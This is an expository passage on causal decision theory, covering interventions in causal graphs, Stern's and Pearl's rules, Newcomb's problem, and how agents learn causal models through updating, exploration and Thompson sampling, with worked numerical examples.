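The condition allows smoking and cancer to be correlated in the whole population. But smokers must get cancer exactly as often as non-smokers, both among people with the gene and among people without it. More generally, if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause.

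This is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. If we left out the gene, smoking and cancer would be correlated, but nothing in the graph would explain the correlation.

Two independent causes can also become correlated once we know about their common effect. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, describes a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Learning whether one supply is contaminated gives her no evidence about the other. But if she gets food poisoning and then learns that lunch was safe, she should suspect dinner.

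### How an intervention removes an arrow

A numerical example for the gene graph shows how observing an act differs from intervening to bring it about. Suppose that in a population of 360 people, 40% of those with the gene get cancer and nobody else does.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 60 (24 get cancer) | 30 (12 get cancer) |
| Does not have the gene | 60 (0 get cancer) | 210 (0 get cancer) |

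A third of the population smokes. The cancer rate is 20% among smokers (24 in 120) and 5% among non-smokers (12 in 240). Smoking makes no difference within either row.

The Markov condition allows us to write the probability of any combination of the three variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

$$P(G, S, C) = P(G)\,P(S \mid G)\,P(C \mid G)$$

An intervention that makes someone smoke removes the arrow from the gene to smoking, and with it the middle factor:

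$$\text{Smoking} \qquad \text{Gene} \rightarrow \text{Cancer} \qquad\qquad P(G, C \mid do(S)) = P(G)\,P(C \mid G)$$

Half of smokers have the gene, so the probability of cancer given that someone smokes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But only a quarter of the whole population has it, and making people smoke would not change their genes. The probability of cancer given do(smoke) is therefore 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. It is also 0.1 given do(don't smoke).

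Another way to get this result is to keep the arrow from the gene to smoking and add a variable for the intervention, with its own arrow into smoking. The new variable has no causes in the graph, and its value determines whether someone is forced to smoke, forced not to, or left under the gene's usual influence. By the Markov condition, the new variable is independent of the gene, so conditioning on an intervention to smoke also gives a cancer rate of 0.1.

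### The rule for an agent who knows the graph

In 1994 the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used this second method to reinterpret the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. They proposed that everyone should use EDT's formula, but that an agent who regards its decision as an intervention should condition on the intervention instead of the act. Pearl's version of the rule is

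$$EU(a) = \sum_y P(y \mid do(a))\, U(y)$$

where the $y$ are the possible outcomes. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to an agent and cancer costs 100. If the agent knows that the gene graph is true, smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 and abstaining has −10, so it should smoke. With ordinary conditional probabilities, smoking would come to 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining to −5.

According to Meek and Glymour, the two sides agree about what makes a choice rational but disagree about whether a decision is an intervention. Meek and Glymour took no side on this. Pearl thinks it is common sense for an agent to regard its decisions as interventions. Christopher Hitchcock more modestly recommends using causal models to state explicitly what a decision problem assumes about causes and which question we are asking about it. He calls this causal decision metatheory.

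Graphs are useful for this because they reveal cases that are hard to find by intuition. Stern uses the food-poisoning pattern to construct a version of the smoking problem in which the act and the cancer have no common cause. Muggsy knows that he is short. On his planet, two genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy would dislike smoking, but abstaining is evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that the cancer gene explains his height. EDT can therefore recommend smoking, although he would not enjoy it and it would not protect him. An intervention on smoking is independent of both genes, so Pearl's rule recommends abstaining.

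Stern also describes a case in which an act affects an outcome without being evidence about it. Smoking causes cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them, and the two effects cancel out in the population. Suppose, for example, that half of people have the gene, and that three quarters of them smoke but only a quarter of everyone else does. The risk of cancer is 20% for smokers with the gene and 0 for non-smokers with it. Without the gene, it is 60% for smokers and 40% for non-smokers. Overall, 30% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers get cancer. An evidential theorist who doesn't know whether they have the gene would see no cancer-related reason to abstain. Under intervention, the risk is 40% for smoking and 20% for abstaining.

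### The rule for an agent who is unsure of the graph

Pearl's rule needs a graph, and an agent may not know which graph is right. Stern's *interventionist decision theory*, which also appeared as an article, *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), puts graphs into Lewis's rule. Each $K$ is now a pair consisting of a causal graph and a chance distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. If $C(K)$ is the agent's credence in the pair, then

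$$EU(a) = \sum_K C(K)\, V(do(a) \wedge K), \qquad V(do(a) \wedge K) = \sum_y P_K(y \mid do(a))\, U(y)$$

An agent who considers two graphs, and two chance distributions for each of them, therefore averages over four hypotheses.

Suppose an agent knows only the statistics for smoking: a third of people smoke, 20% of smokers get cancer, and 5% of non-smokers do. The population with the gene fits these figures. So does a population in which there is no such gene and smoking raises the risk of cancer from 5% to 20%. In the second population, nothing causes both smoking and cancer, so the observed rates are also the rates under intervention. With the same utilities as before, the agent has this table:

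| | Smoking causes cancer | A gene causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 | 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0 |
| Don't smoke | −0.05 × 100 = −5 | −0.1 × 100 = −10 |

If the agent's credence in the first graph is $p$, smoking has an expected utility of $-10p$ and abstaining has an expected utility of $-5p - 10(1 - p) = 5p - 10$. Smoking is better only if $p$ is below 2/3. For example, at $p = 1/2$ the expected utility is −5 for smoking and −7.5 for abstaining.

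EDT assigns smoking −10 and abstaining −5 whatever $p$ is, because the observed rates are the same on both graphs. More data on these rates would not help the causal agent choose between the graphs. The agent would need an experiment or some other information about how smoking and cancer arise.

### Reasoning with few variables

Joyce had objected that Lewis's rule does not help with the "small world" decisions people actually face. Stern answers that a graph may leave out almost everything. If the gene causes cancer only by changing what people like to eat, the three-variable graph is still correct, since it doesn't rule out intermediate steps between the gene and cancer. The graph may also leave out other causes of cancer, provided they don't influence smoking or the gene. A hypothesis with few variables therefore stands for all the more detailed hypotheses that agree with it.

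Stern thinks that graphs also describe the agent's reasoning better than counterfactuals do. Most people who would smoke in the gene case would say that they cannot change their genes, and they have no view about which theory of counterfactuals is correct. Ellery Eells had similarly complained that the counterfactual version of CDT gets the right answers for the wrong reason.

The agent must still include every common cause of the variables it considers, and real agents can rarely be sure that they have done so. Stern suggests including anything that might be a common cause and dividing credence between graphs in which it is one and graphs in which it is not. If that is too demanding, Stern allows that an agent might ignore some common causes, but counts this as a departure from ideal rationality.

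A short list of variables also weakens Lewis's argument that the agent cannot influence which hypothesis is true, because that argument depends on the hypotheses being complete. Stern replies that a graph already includes the effects of intervening on the act. If this is not enough, we can require the graph to include every causal connection between the agent's choice and the hypotheses. For the student who can take a course in study skills, the graph would then need a variable for the course, but not a description of the whole world.

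### Why the agent should not merge its hypotheses first

An agent could try to keep Pearl's rule by merging its hypotheses into one probability distribution and then conditioning on the intervention. Stern argues that this can bring back the correlations the intervention was supposed to remove. Schwarz gives an example in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. An agent is certain that its intervention has no effect on some outcome, but is unsure about the chances and gives two hypotheses a credence of 1/2 each. On $H_1$, the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9, independently of each other. On $H_2$, each has a chance of 0.1.

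Its credence in the outcome is then 0.5. But if it learns that the intervention occurs, its credence in $H_1$ rises to 0.9, and its credence in the outcome rises to

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If the agent learns that the intervention does not occur, its credence in the outcome is 0.18. These credences are sensible, because the intervention is evidence about the chances, but they are a bad basis for a causal theory of choice. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 and the intervention costs 10. An agent who conditions on the intervention values intervening at 82 − 10 = 72 and not intervening at 18, so it pays 10 for something that has no effect. Stern's rule keeps the weight of each hypothesis at 1/2, so intervening is worth 50 − 10 = 40, not intervening is worth 50, and the agent does not intervene.

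The problem depends on how we read $P(y \mid do(a))$ for an agent who is unsure of the chances. If it means the average of the chances under intervention, weighted by the agent's present credence in each hypothesis, Pearl's rule agrees with Stern's. Meek and Glymour cannot read it this way because they want to keep EDT's formula, in which learning about the act may change the weights.

In *The Chances of Choices*, a later work, Stern looks for a way to save their idea. If all of the agent's options have the same chance on every hypothesis, choosing one is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Schwarz's example, the intervention would have a chance of 0.5 on both $H_1$ and $H_2$, and the agent's credence in the outcome would stay at 0.5. The reason Stern offers for accepting this restriction is that a choice is not fully the agent's own if the chances already favour one option. But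 people's habits and character usually make one option more likely before they decide, and Stern does not claim to have settled whether such decisions count as genuine choices.

### Is an ordinary act an intervention?

Schwarz has two objections to treating acts as interventions, and both apply to Stern's rule as well as Pearl's. The first is that the agent may have no intervention to make. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and a Newcomb predictor makes mistakes only because its evidence about the agent is imperfect. Then the choice has no independent cause, but the agent still has to decide. Many people study decision theory to program artificial agents, and a robot has decisions to make even if its program and inputs determine all of them.

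The second objection concerns an independent cause that the agent does not control. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention, since they influence the choice and are independent of everything else in the graph. But it would be odd to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if the agent's muscles had twitched.

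Someone who follows Pearl can reply that do(a) replaces the equation for the act. It is then a way of supposing that the act occurs and needs no independent cause, so the calculation is always possible. This answers the charge that the rule may be impossible to apply, but the reply is only partial because it leaves the interventionist without an argument from the Markov condition. An agent that believes its disposition will determine what it does needs some other reason to suppose its act in this way.

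Stern accepts that an agent may have good reason to think it is not intervening. If a predictor could not be wrong, nothing could change the agent's choice independently of the earlier behaviour the predictor relied on. The same is true if the predictor is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes only when the air pressure fluctuates, since the agent does not control the air pressure. Stern thinks the agent should use ordinary conditional probabilities and take one box in both cases.

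Suppose the agent is unsure whether it is intervening, and has credence $c$ that it is. One simple rule weights the expected utility under intervention by $c$ and the evidential expected utility by $1 - c$. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, two-boxing is better by $1,000 if the agent is intervening, and one-boxing is better by $899,000 if it is not. In the second case, the expected payoffs are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. Under this rule, the agent should therefore two-box only if $c$ is above 899/900.

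Stern rejects this rule because there is more than one way to fail to intervene. For example, suppose Moriah wants to dye her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows it has nothing to do with her intention to dye her skin. She is less sure whether an obsession with Halloween, which also gets children ostracised at school, caused that intention, so she is not certain that she is intervening. The rule would then count the link between yellowish skin and fatigue against dyeing her skin, although she knows this link is irrelevant to her choice.

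Stern's solution is to make the agent's intention a variable in the graph. The hypotheses can then differ about what causes the intention:

$$EU(a) = \sum_K C(K)\, V(I_a \wedge K)$$

Here $I_a$ is the intention to do $a$. In some of Moriah's hypotheses, the obsession causes her intention, so she takes the risk of being ostracised into account. Iron deficiency doesn't cause her intention in any of them, so she ignores the fatigue.

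This rule changes the advice in the smoking example. Suppose the agent is certain that the gene causes both smoking and cancer, and has a credence of $q$ that the gene also works through the agent's intentions. If it does, the intention to smoke is as bad a sign as smoking is in the population, and the agent should use the observed rates of 20% and 5%. Smoking has an expected utility of $-10q$ and abstaining has $5q - 10$. These are the same formulas as before with $q$ in place of $p$, so the agent should abstain if $q$ is above 2/3, even though it is certain that smoking is harmless.

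Stern acknowledges that most philosophers think the agent should smoke in that case. He suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening, and that nothing in the example prompts them to question this. Some interventionists would reply that an agent who is not intervening has no genuine choice, so it should ignore that possibility. Stern, following Michael Dummett, answers that the agent has a choice as long as it does not know what it will do and will do whatever it decides. This seems right, but it does not show that the correlation should affect the decision. Lewis's rule also applies to an agent who doubts that it is intervening. If the states are "I have the gene" and "I don't have the gene", smoking is better by 10 in each, whatever caused the intention.

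### The two states of Newcomb's problem

This suggests that interventionists could do without the notion of intervention by using finer hypotheses, as Schwarz at first proposed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would consider two models with the same graph. In one, the opaque box is empty with probability 1, and in the other, it contains $1,000,000 with probability 1. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each model, even if the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The result is Lewis's theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

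Schwarz withdrew the proposal in *IDT again* after talking to Stern, because the two models break conditions that causal models usually have to meet. If the box is certain to be empty, its contents are independent of everything, including the prediction, even though the graph has an arrow from the prediction to the box. This violates *faithfulness*, which requires variables that the graph connects to be correlated. It also violates *minimality*, which forbids arrows that we could remove without breaking the Markov condition, since we could remove this one. Faithfulness is more often in doubt, and the case of the protective gene violates it too, but minimality is widely taken as an axiom.

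Schwarz considers keeping the arrow by insisting that the contents would still depend on the prediction, even though their probability is 1. But the prediction is also linked to the agent's choice, so the choice might again become evidence about the box. To prevent this, the conditional probabilities would have to run in only one direction, and ordinary ones don't. He concludes that an interventionist who uses standard models and knows how accurate the predictor is has to treat Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis. Because the agent is confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides, it can hardly regard its decision as an independent cause of the act either. Schwarz thinks that even Stern's rule would then recommend acting on a mere correlation.

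Structural equations avoid the technical part of this difficulty. The agent can treat its earlier disposition as an exogenous variable whose value it does not know. One set of equations then covers both a full box and an empty one, and every arrow represents a dependence between variables. Replacing the equation for the choice leaves the contents unchanged, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the disposition. But this uses do(a) to separate the choice from the disposition that produced it, which is the step Schwarz questioned.

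### Finding an agent's causal model in its preferences

Armendt's theorem shows how an agent's preferences can pick out a suitable partition for CDT. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove a similar result for structural equations. They ask when an agent's preferences over interventions reveal what the agent thinks causes what.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, the conference version of Halpern and Piermont's paper, uses the US Federal Reserve's choice of interest rate as an example. Each variable is either high (1) or low (0). Inflation is low if the interest rate is high, and high if the rate is low. Employment is high unless the interest rate is high and economic growth is low. The Fed's utility is twice the value of employment minus the value of inflation. A low rate is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1 whether growth is high or low, while a high rate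 is worth 2 if growth is high and 0 if it is low. The Fed should choose a high rate only if its credence in high growth is above 1/2.

The theorem uses this reasoning in reverse. Suppose the Fed is indifferent between setting a high interest rate and doing so while also forcing inflation to be low. If it cares about inflation, it must think that the high rate would make inflation low anyway. Enough preferences of this kind reveal the whole set of equations.

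The agent must rank all interventions, including conditional ones such as "if growth is high, set a high rate; otherwise, set a low one". A *context* is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

- *Cancellation*: if two lists of acts prescribe the same interventions the same number of times in every situation, the agent cannot prefer the acts in one list overall.
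- *Model uniqueness*: for each context, the agent takes at most one assignment of values to the other variables seriously.
- *Definiteness*: after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
- *Centeredness*: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
- *Recursivity*: the agent's causal judgements do not go round in a circle.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a causal model $M$, a probability $p$ over contexts and a utility function $U$ such that it prefers acts with a higher value of

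$$\sum_u p(u)\, U(M_a(u))$$

where $M_a(u)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in context $u$. The model is unique, at least for contexts the agent takes seriously, if and only if a stronger form of definiteness holds. For every intervention and every other variable, there must be exactly one value that the agent would regard as making no difference if it were imposed as well. An agent who did not care about inflation would fail this test, since its preferences could not show what it thinks interest rates do to inflation.

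Stern's rule requires credences over different models, which the theorem does not give the agent. The model uniqueness axiom rules them out, and the conference paper states that the agent is certain of the model. The theorem's probabilities concern only the context. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) represents uncertainty about the context with a fixed probability distribution and uncertainty about the model with the agent's own beliefs.

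Some uncertainty about causes can still be expressed as uncertainty about the context. In the Fed's model, the interest rate affects employment only when growth is low, so if the Fed does not know the growth rate, it does not know whether the interest rate affects employment. The smoker's model could likewise include an exogenous variable that switches the effect of smoking on or off. But the recursivity axiom requires a single causal order for all contexts. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent who is unsure whether poor sleep causes anxiety or anxiety causes poor sleep, although Stern's rule would represent that uncertainty with two graphs.

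## Learning the true model and approximating the best act

The rules so far take an agent's credences in its world models as given. An agent that acts repeatedly can improve them, because the result of each act is evidence about which model is true. Joseph Halpern, Evan Piermont and Marie-Louise Vierø describe an exact procedure for such an agent in *Unintended Consequences*. In each round, the agent chooses an act, observes some of the results and revises its credences.

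The world models are sets of structural equations. The same model is true in every round, but the context (the values of the exogenous variables) varies at random, with probabilities that the agent knows. Suppose the agent sets a variable X to x and then sees that another variable Y has the value y. Let $P_M(y \mid do(x))$ be the total probability of the contexts in which model $M$ gives that result. The agent's new credence in $M$ is

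$$\mathrm{Cr}_{\text{new}}(M) = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(M)\, P_M(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{M'} \mathrm{Cr}(M')\, P_{M'}(y \mid do(x))}$$

For example, suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. It is sure that one lever pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, and its credence that the right-hand lever is the better one is 1/2. If it pulls the right-hand lever and wins, that credence rises to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. If it loses, the credence falls to 0.125/(0.125 + 0.25) = 1/3.

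### The value of information

An agent that will use its credences again has a reason to choose acts that improve them. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø include this in the value of an act:

$$\mathrm{Val}(a, \mathrm{Cr}) = \sum_M \mathrm{Cr}(M) \sum_u p(u) \left[\, U(M_a(u)) + \delta \max_{a'} \mathrm{Val}(a', \mathrm{Cr}_{\text{new}}) \right]$$

Here $p(u)$ is the probability of context $u$, and $M_a(u)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in that context if $M$ is true. The first term in the brackets is today's utility. The second is the value of facing the same choice tomorrow, with the credences the agent would have after seeing today's result. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow's utility counts today.

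Suppose an agent has three models and three acts:

| | Model 1 (credence 0.4) | Model 2 (credence 0.3) | Model 3 (credence 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent will choose only once, it should choose C. But if it will face the same choice again, a single trial of A or B would show whether Model 1 is true. After that it could get 10 a round if Model 1 is true and 8 if it is not, which is 8.8 on average. It would learn nothing from choosing C, because C yields 6 in every model.

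Starting with B is therefore worth $4.8 + 8.8\delta/(1-\delta)$ and always choosing C is worth $6/(1-\delta)$, so starting with B is better if $\delta$ is above 0.3. An agent that starts with B gives up 1.2 in the first round in return for what it learns.

### False beliefs that the chosen act never tests

An agent is in a *steady state* if the act it considers best never produces a result that changes its credences, so it keeps choosing that act. In the example above, an agent with $\delta$ below 0.3 is in a steady state from the start. It chooses C every time and never finds out which of the other acts would have been better.

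An agent can also be in a steady state with false beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* describes an imaginary tribe whose members are certain that the sun will rise only if they perform a ritual before dawn. They expect a utility of 9 on a day with the ritual and 0 on a day without it. They perform it every day and the sun always rises, as their model predicts. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model, but because they are certain of it, they see no value in the experiment.

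Even a tribe with some doubt may never run the experiment. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual costs 1, and the tribe has a credence of $\varepsilon$ that the sun would rise anyway. Performing the ritual for ever is worth $9/(1-\delta)$. Skipping it once is worth $10/(1-\delta)$ if the sun rises anyway and $9\delta/(1-\delta)$ if it does not, so the tribe should skip it only if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{9(1-\delta)}{10 - 9\delta}$$

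With $\delta = 0.99$, this threshold is about 8.3%, so a tribe with 5% credence in the truth would maximize its expected utility by never checking.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if there is only one possible context, so that each act has the same result every time. There are finitely many models, and any result that changes the agent's credences rules out at least one of them. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent could come to believe, though its initial credence in that model may be zero. To allow for this, they specify in advance what the agent would believe after every result, including those it considers impossible.

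### An agent that never settles

If the context varies, the agent may never reach a steady state. In the two-lever example, this happens if both levers in fact pay out 50% of the time, a possibility the agent has not considered. While it pulls the right lever, each win multiplies the odds that the right lever is better by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Wins and losses are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75, so the agent eventually becomes confident that the left lever is better and switches to it. The same thing then happens with the left lever, and the agent keeps switching between them forever.

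The agent loses nothing by switching, because the levers are equally good. But the example shows that an agent whose models are all false may never settle into stable behaviour, even with unlimited data.

### Why an agent's own acts are not evidence

The updating rule uses the probability of the result given the act, but not the probability of the act. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, explain why by comparing the agent to a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more data. The simulated data only reflect what she already believes, so she should not use them to revise the model. But if she sends them to the source of the original data and the source responds, the response is new evidence, which she has to interpret in light of what she sent.

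An agent should likewise learn from how the world responds to its acts, but not from the fact that it chose them. After acts $a_1, \dots, a_t$ and observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, its credence in a model is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Cr}(M) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P_M(o_\tau \mid a_1, o_1, \dots, a_\tau)$$

There is one factor for each observation and none for the acts. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) likewise says that the agent should predict observations given its acts, but not the acts themselves.

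Ortega and Braun tested this in a simulation with two possible environments. In environment 0, the agent observes a 0 in 60% of rounds, and a suitable policy chooses act 0 in 90% of them. Environment 1 is the mirror image. An agent that does not know which environment it is in picks one at random, according to its credences, and follows the policy for that one.

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each environment, chooses act 1 and then observes a 0. The observation favours environment 0 by 3 to 2, so the agent's credence in environment 1 should fall to 0.4. If the agent also counted its own act as evidence, the act would favour environment 1 by 9 to 1, and its credence in environment 1 would rise to 6/7. In the simulations, agents that made this mistake sometimes settled on the wrong environment, while agents that treated their acts as interventions always settled on the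 right one.

### Causal decision theory for sequences of acts

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended CDT to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The environment has a hidden state $s$, which may influence both the agent's acts and what it observes. If $h$ is the history of acts and observations so far, the value of an act is

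$$V(h, a) = \sum_e P(e \mid h, do(a)) \left[ U(e) + \max_{a'} V(hae, a') \right]$$

$$P(e \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(e \mid s, h, a)$$

where $e$ is the next observation. The agent has a fixed lifetime, so it can work backwards from the last round. EDT would replace $P(s \mid h)$ with $P(s \mid h, a)$, which counts the act under consideration as evidence about the hidden state.

In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can first pay $300,000 for a contract that makes it pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under the contract, one-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. A causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, because signing influences the prediction, but refuses if the offer comes afterwards.

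In another version, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent does not care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes either way. An evidential agent avoids looking, because it would take both boxes once it knew what was inside, and the opaque box is probably empty for an agent disposed to do that.

EDT has two sequential versions, one that treats only the next act as evidence and one that treats the agent's whole future policy that way. Everitt and colleagues find only one sequential version of CDT. An intervention is not evidence about the hidden state, so the agent's prediction of its next observation is the same whether it intervenes on the next act or on all its future acts.

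Everitt and colleagues count *past* acts as evidence, since the history $h$ includes them. Ortega and Braun do not, because their agent chooses at random according to its own credences and so cannot learn anything new from its acts. In Everitt and colleagues' paper, the hidden state may have influenced the agent without its knowledge. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats. CDT recommends petting a kitten, because petting does not cause the infection. But having petted one is slight evidence of infection, so the person then has a little more reason to see a doctor.

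Counting past acts as evidence causes a problem if the agent does it while planning. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking gives pleasure in the first round, and any cancer appears in the second. To evaluate the second round of a plan to smoke, the formula uses $P(s \mid h)$, where $h$ is a history in which the agent has smoked. It therefore assigns the plan the higher cancer rate observed among smokers. With the earlier figures, the agent abstains, as EDT recommends.

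To follow CDT, the agent has to keep treating its planned acts as interventions when it evaluates later rounds. The risk of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, so it smokes. The value function in *Unintended Consequences* works this way because its update never uses the choice of an act as evidence.

### Too many models and too many futures

The exact procedure is feasible only for very small problems. If $G_n$ is the number of possible causal graphs on $n$ named variables, a formula due to Robert Robinson gives

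$$G_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, G_{n-k}, \qquad G_0 = 1$$

There are 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four, 29,281 on five and about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ on ten. Durand, Annadani and colleagues (2025) cite this growth in *Causal Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Causal Graphs* as the reason exact credences over all graphs are infeasible to compute. Each graph is also compatible with many sets of equations.

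Planning several rounds ahead multiplies the computation an agent has to do. If the agent has three acts with two possible results each, every possible future splits into six each round. Ten rounds give about 60 million futures, and the agent has to evaluate each of them in every model.

### Leaving out variables

The simplest way to reduce the number of models is to consider fewer variables. An agent that cuts its list from ten variables to five has 29,281 graphs to consider instead of $4.2 \times 10^{18}$, but it may leave out a variable that matters.

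*Unintended Consequences* illustrates this with a story about a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model includes the bounty, hunting and the number of snakes, but not the possibility that people will breed snakes for the money. In this model, the bounty has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has −2, so he offers the bounty. People breed cobras, many escape, and the actual utility is −5. The governor's act happens to test his model, so he discovers the mistake and withdraws the bounty. If he had thought the bounty was too expensive to try, he would never have learned that his model was wrong.

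An agent may suspect that its models leave something out without knowing what. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø represent this by giving each act $a$ a probability $\xi(a)$ of producing a result that none of the agent's models can explain. If $v^*$ is the value the agent places on such a discovery, the act is worth

$$\xi(a)\, v^* + (1 - \xi(a)) \times (\text{its value according to the agent's models})$$

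Acts that might produce a surprise become attractive when the familiar ones have low expected value. This method's weakness is that the agent has to estimate $\xi$ and $v^*$ without any model of what it might discover.

An agent can safely leave some of the causal graph unlearned. Durand and colleagues work on *causal Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for finding the best intervention when each trial is expensive. One of their examples is a doctor choosing drugs and doses to lower a patient's level of prostate-specific antigen. Their method learns only which variables directly cause the outcome. With nine variables besides the outcome, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of direct causes.

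This is enough if the agent can set all the direct causes, the outcome does not affect the other variables, and no hidden factor influences both the outcome and another variable. Indirect causes can then affect the outcome only through variables the agent controls. The method works on graphs with up to 100 variables. It is less suitable for medicine than the example suggests, because a patient's general health may influence both the treatment and the result.

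*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) studies agents that choose repeatedly and want to minimize *regret*, their total shortfall compared with always choosing the best act. It finds that learning the causal graph is not the best way to do this.

In their survey *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, Huang, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much harm it does to omit a variable. In three simulated problems, they hid a common cause from two of the methods. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding a good intervention and finding it early. With 100 trials per run, some scores fell and others rose, but the changes were no larger than the random variation between runs. For example, one method's score on one problem fell from 0.81 to 0.70, but both figures had standard errors above 0.1. These tests are too noisy to show how much harm the omission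 does.

### Acting on the most probable model

An agent could also keep all its variables but act as if its most probable model were certainly true, so that it has to find the best act in only one model. People may do something similar. *Unintended Consequences* cites research by Neil Bramley and colleagues, who argue that people keep a single causal hypothesis and revise it in small steps.

In the example with three models, Model 1 is the most probable, so the agent chooses A. A has an expected utility of 4, the lowest of the three acts, because there is a 60% chance that Model 1 is false, in which case A yields nothing. The method ignores how much the agent stands to lose if the model is wrong, so it can also reverse an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem.

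The result also depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Each act has the same payoff under Model 2 as under Model 3. If the agent counted them as one model, it would have a credence of 0.6 in that model and would choose B. *AgentCBO* (2026) suggests a principled way to group causal graphs. An agent that only wants a good outcome can treat two graphs as equivalent if they lead to the same choice of interventions, even if some of their arrows differ. Grouping does not solve the first problem, because the agent would still overlook C.

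The method works better when the agent's model can be wrong in only a few ways. In *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) simulated a doctor who knows the causal graph but not the probabilities. In each round, the doctor treats their current beliefs about the probabilities as true, chooses a treatment and updates on the result. In runs of 100 and 200 rounds, the doctor's average reward was similar to that of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each act from experience without a causal model.

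An agent that trusts a single graph is in more danger if that graph is wrong. Huang and colleagues ran several methods using graphs that each had one false, missing or reversed arrow. On a small artificial problem, the method CoCaBO scored 0.68 with the false arrow, 0.34 with the missing one and 0.28 with the reversed one. Another method, cCBO, scored 0.57 with the false arrow and 0.83 with the missing or reversed one. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on how the method uses the graph, and an agent can't assume that false arrows are safer than missing ones.

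### Averaging over sampled models

An agent that cannot average over every model can instead draw a random sample of models, with probabilities equal to its credences. It then works out the utility of each act in each sampled model and chooses the act with the highest average.

In the three-model example, let $f$ be the fraction of draws that are Model 1. The agent's estimates are $10f$ for A, $8(1 - f)$ for B and 6 for C, so it chooses A if $f$ is above 0.6, B if $f$ is below 0.25, and C otherwise. With ten draws, it chooses C about 78% of the time and has an expected utility of about 5.69, compared with 6 if it used the exact average. With 100 draws, it chooses wrongly less than one time in a thousand.

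Sampling is less reliable when an improbable model matters a great deal. Suppose an act would lose 100,000 in a model with a credence of 0.001. This should reduce the act's expected utility by 100, but a sample of 100 models has about a 90% chance of omitting that model, in which case the agent would ignore the danger.

*Causal Entropy Optimization*, a method that Nicola Branchini and colleagues published in 2023, averages over possible graphs while it is still learning which is true. For each intervention, it predicts the average of the effects that the different graphs imply, weighted by their current probabilities. This is Stern's rule with updated credences. The method also measures how uncertain each prediction is:

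$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each graph} + \text{variance between the graphs' predictions}$$

The second term is large when the graphs disagree about what an intervention would do. The method then chooses the intervention with the highest expected information gain, per unit of cost, about the graph and the best achievable outcome together. It therefore does little to resolve arrows that don't affect the choice. But it must repeat this calculation for many possible interventions, and Huang and colleagues consider it practical only for small or medium-sized graphs, unless the agent can rule out most graphs in advance.

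### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one model at random, with probability equal to its credence in that model, and chooses the act that is best in it. The agent then updates on the result and draws again in the next round. Ortega and Braun's agent, which picks an environment and follows the policy for it, works the same way.

In the three-model example, the agent draws Model 1 with probability 0.4 and chooses A, which has an expected utility of 4. Otherwise it draws Model 2 or 3 and chooses B, which has an expected utility of 4.8. Its average in the first round is

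$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 4.8 = 4.48$$

Thompson sampling never chooses C, because C is not the best act in any single model. C is best only for an agent that does not know which model is true, and Thompson sampling ignores that uncertainty once it has drawn a model. It is therefore a poor method for a single choice.

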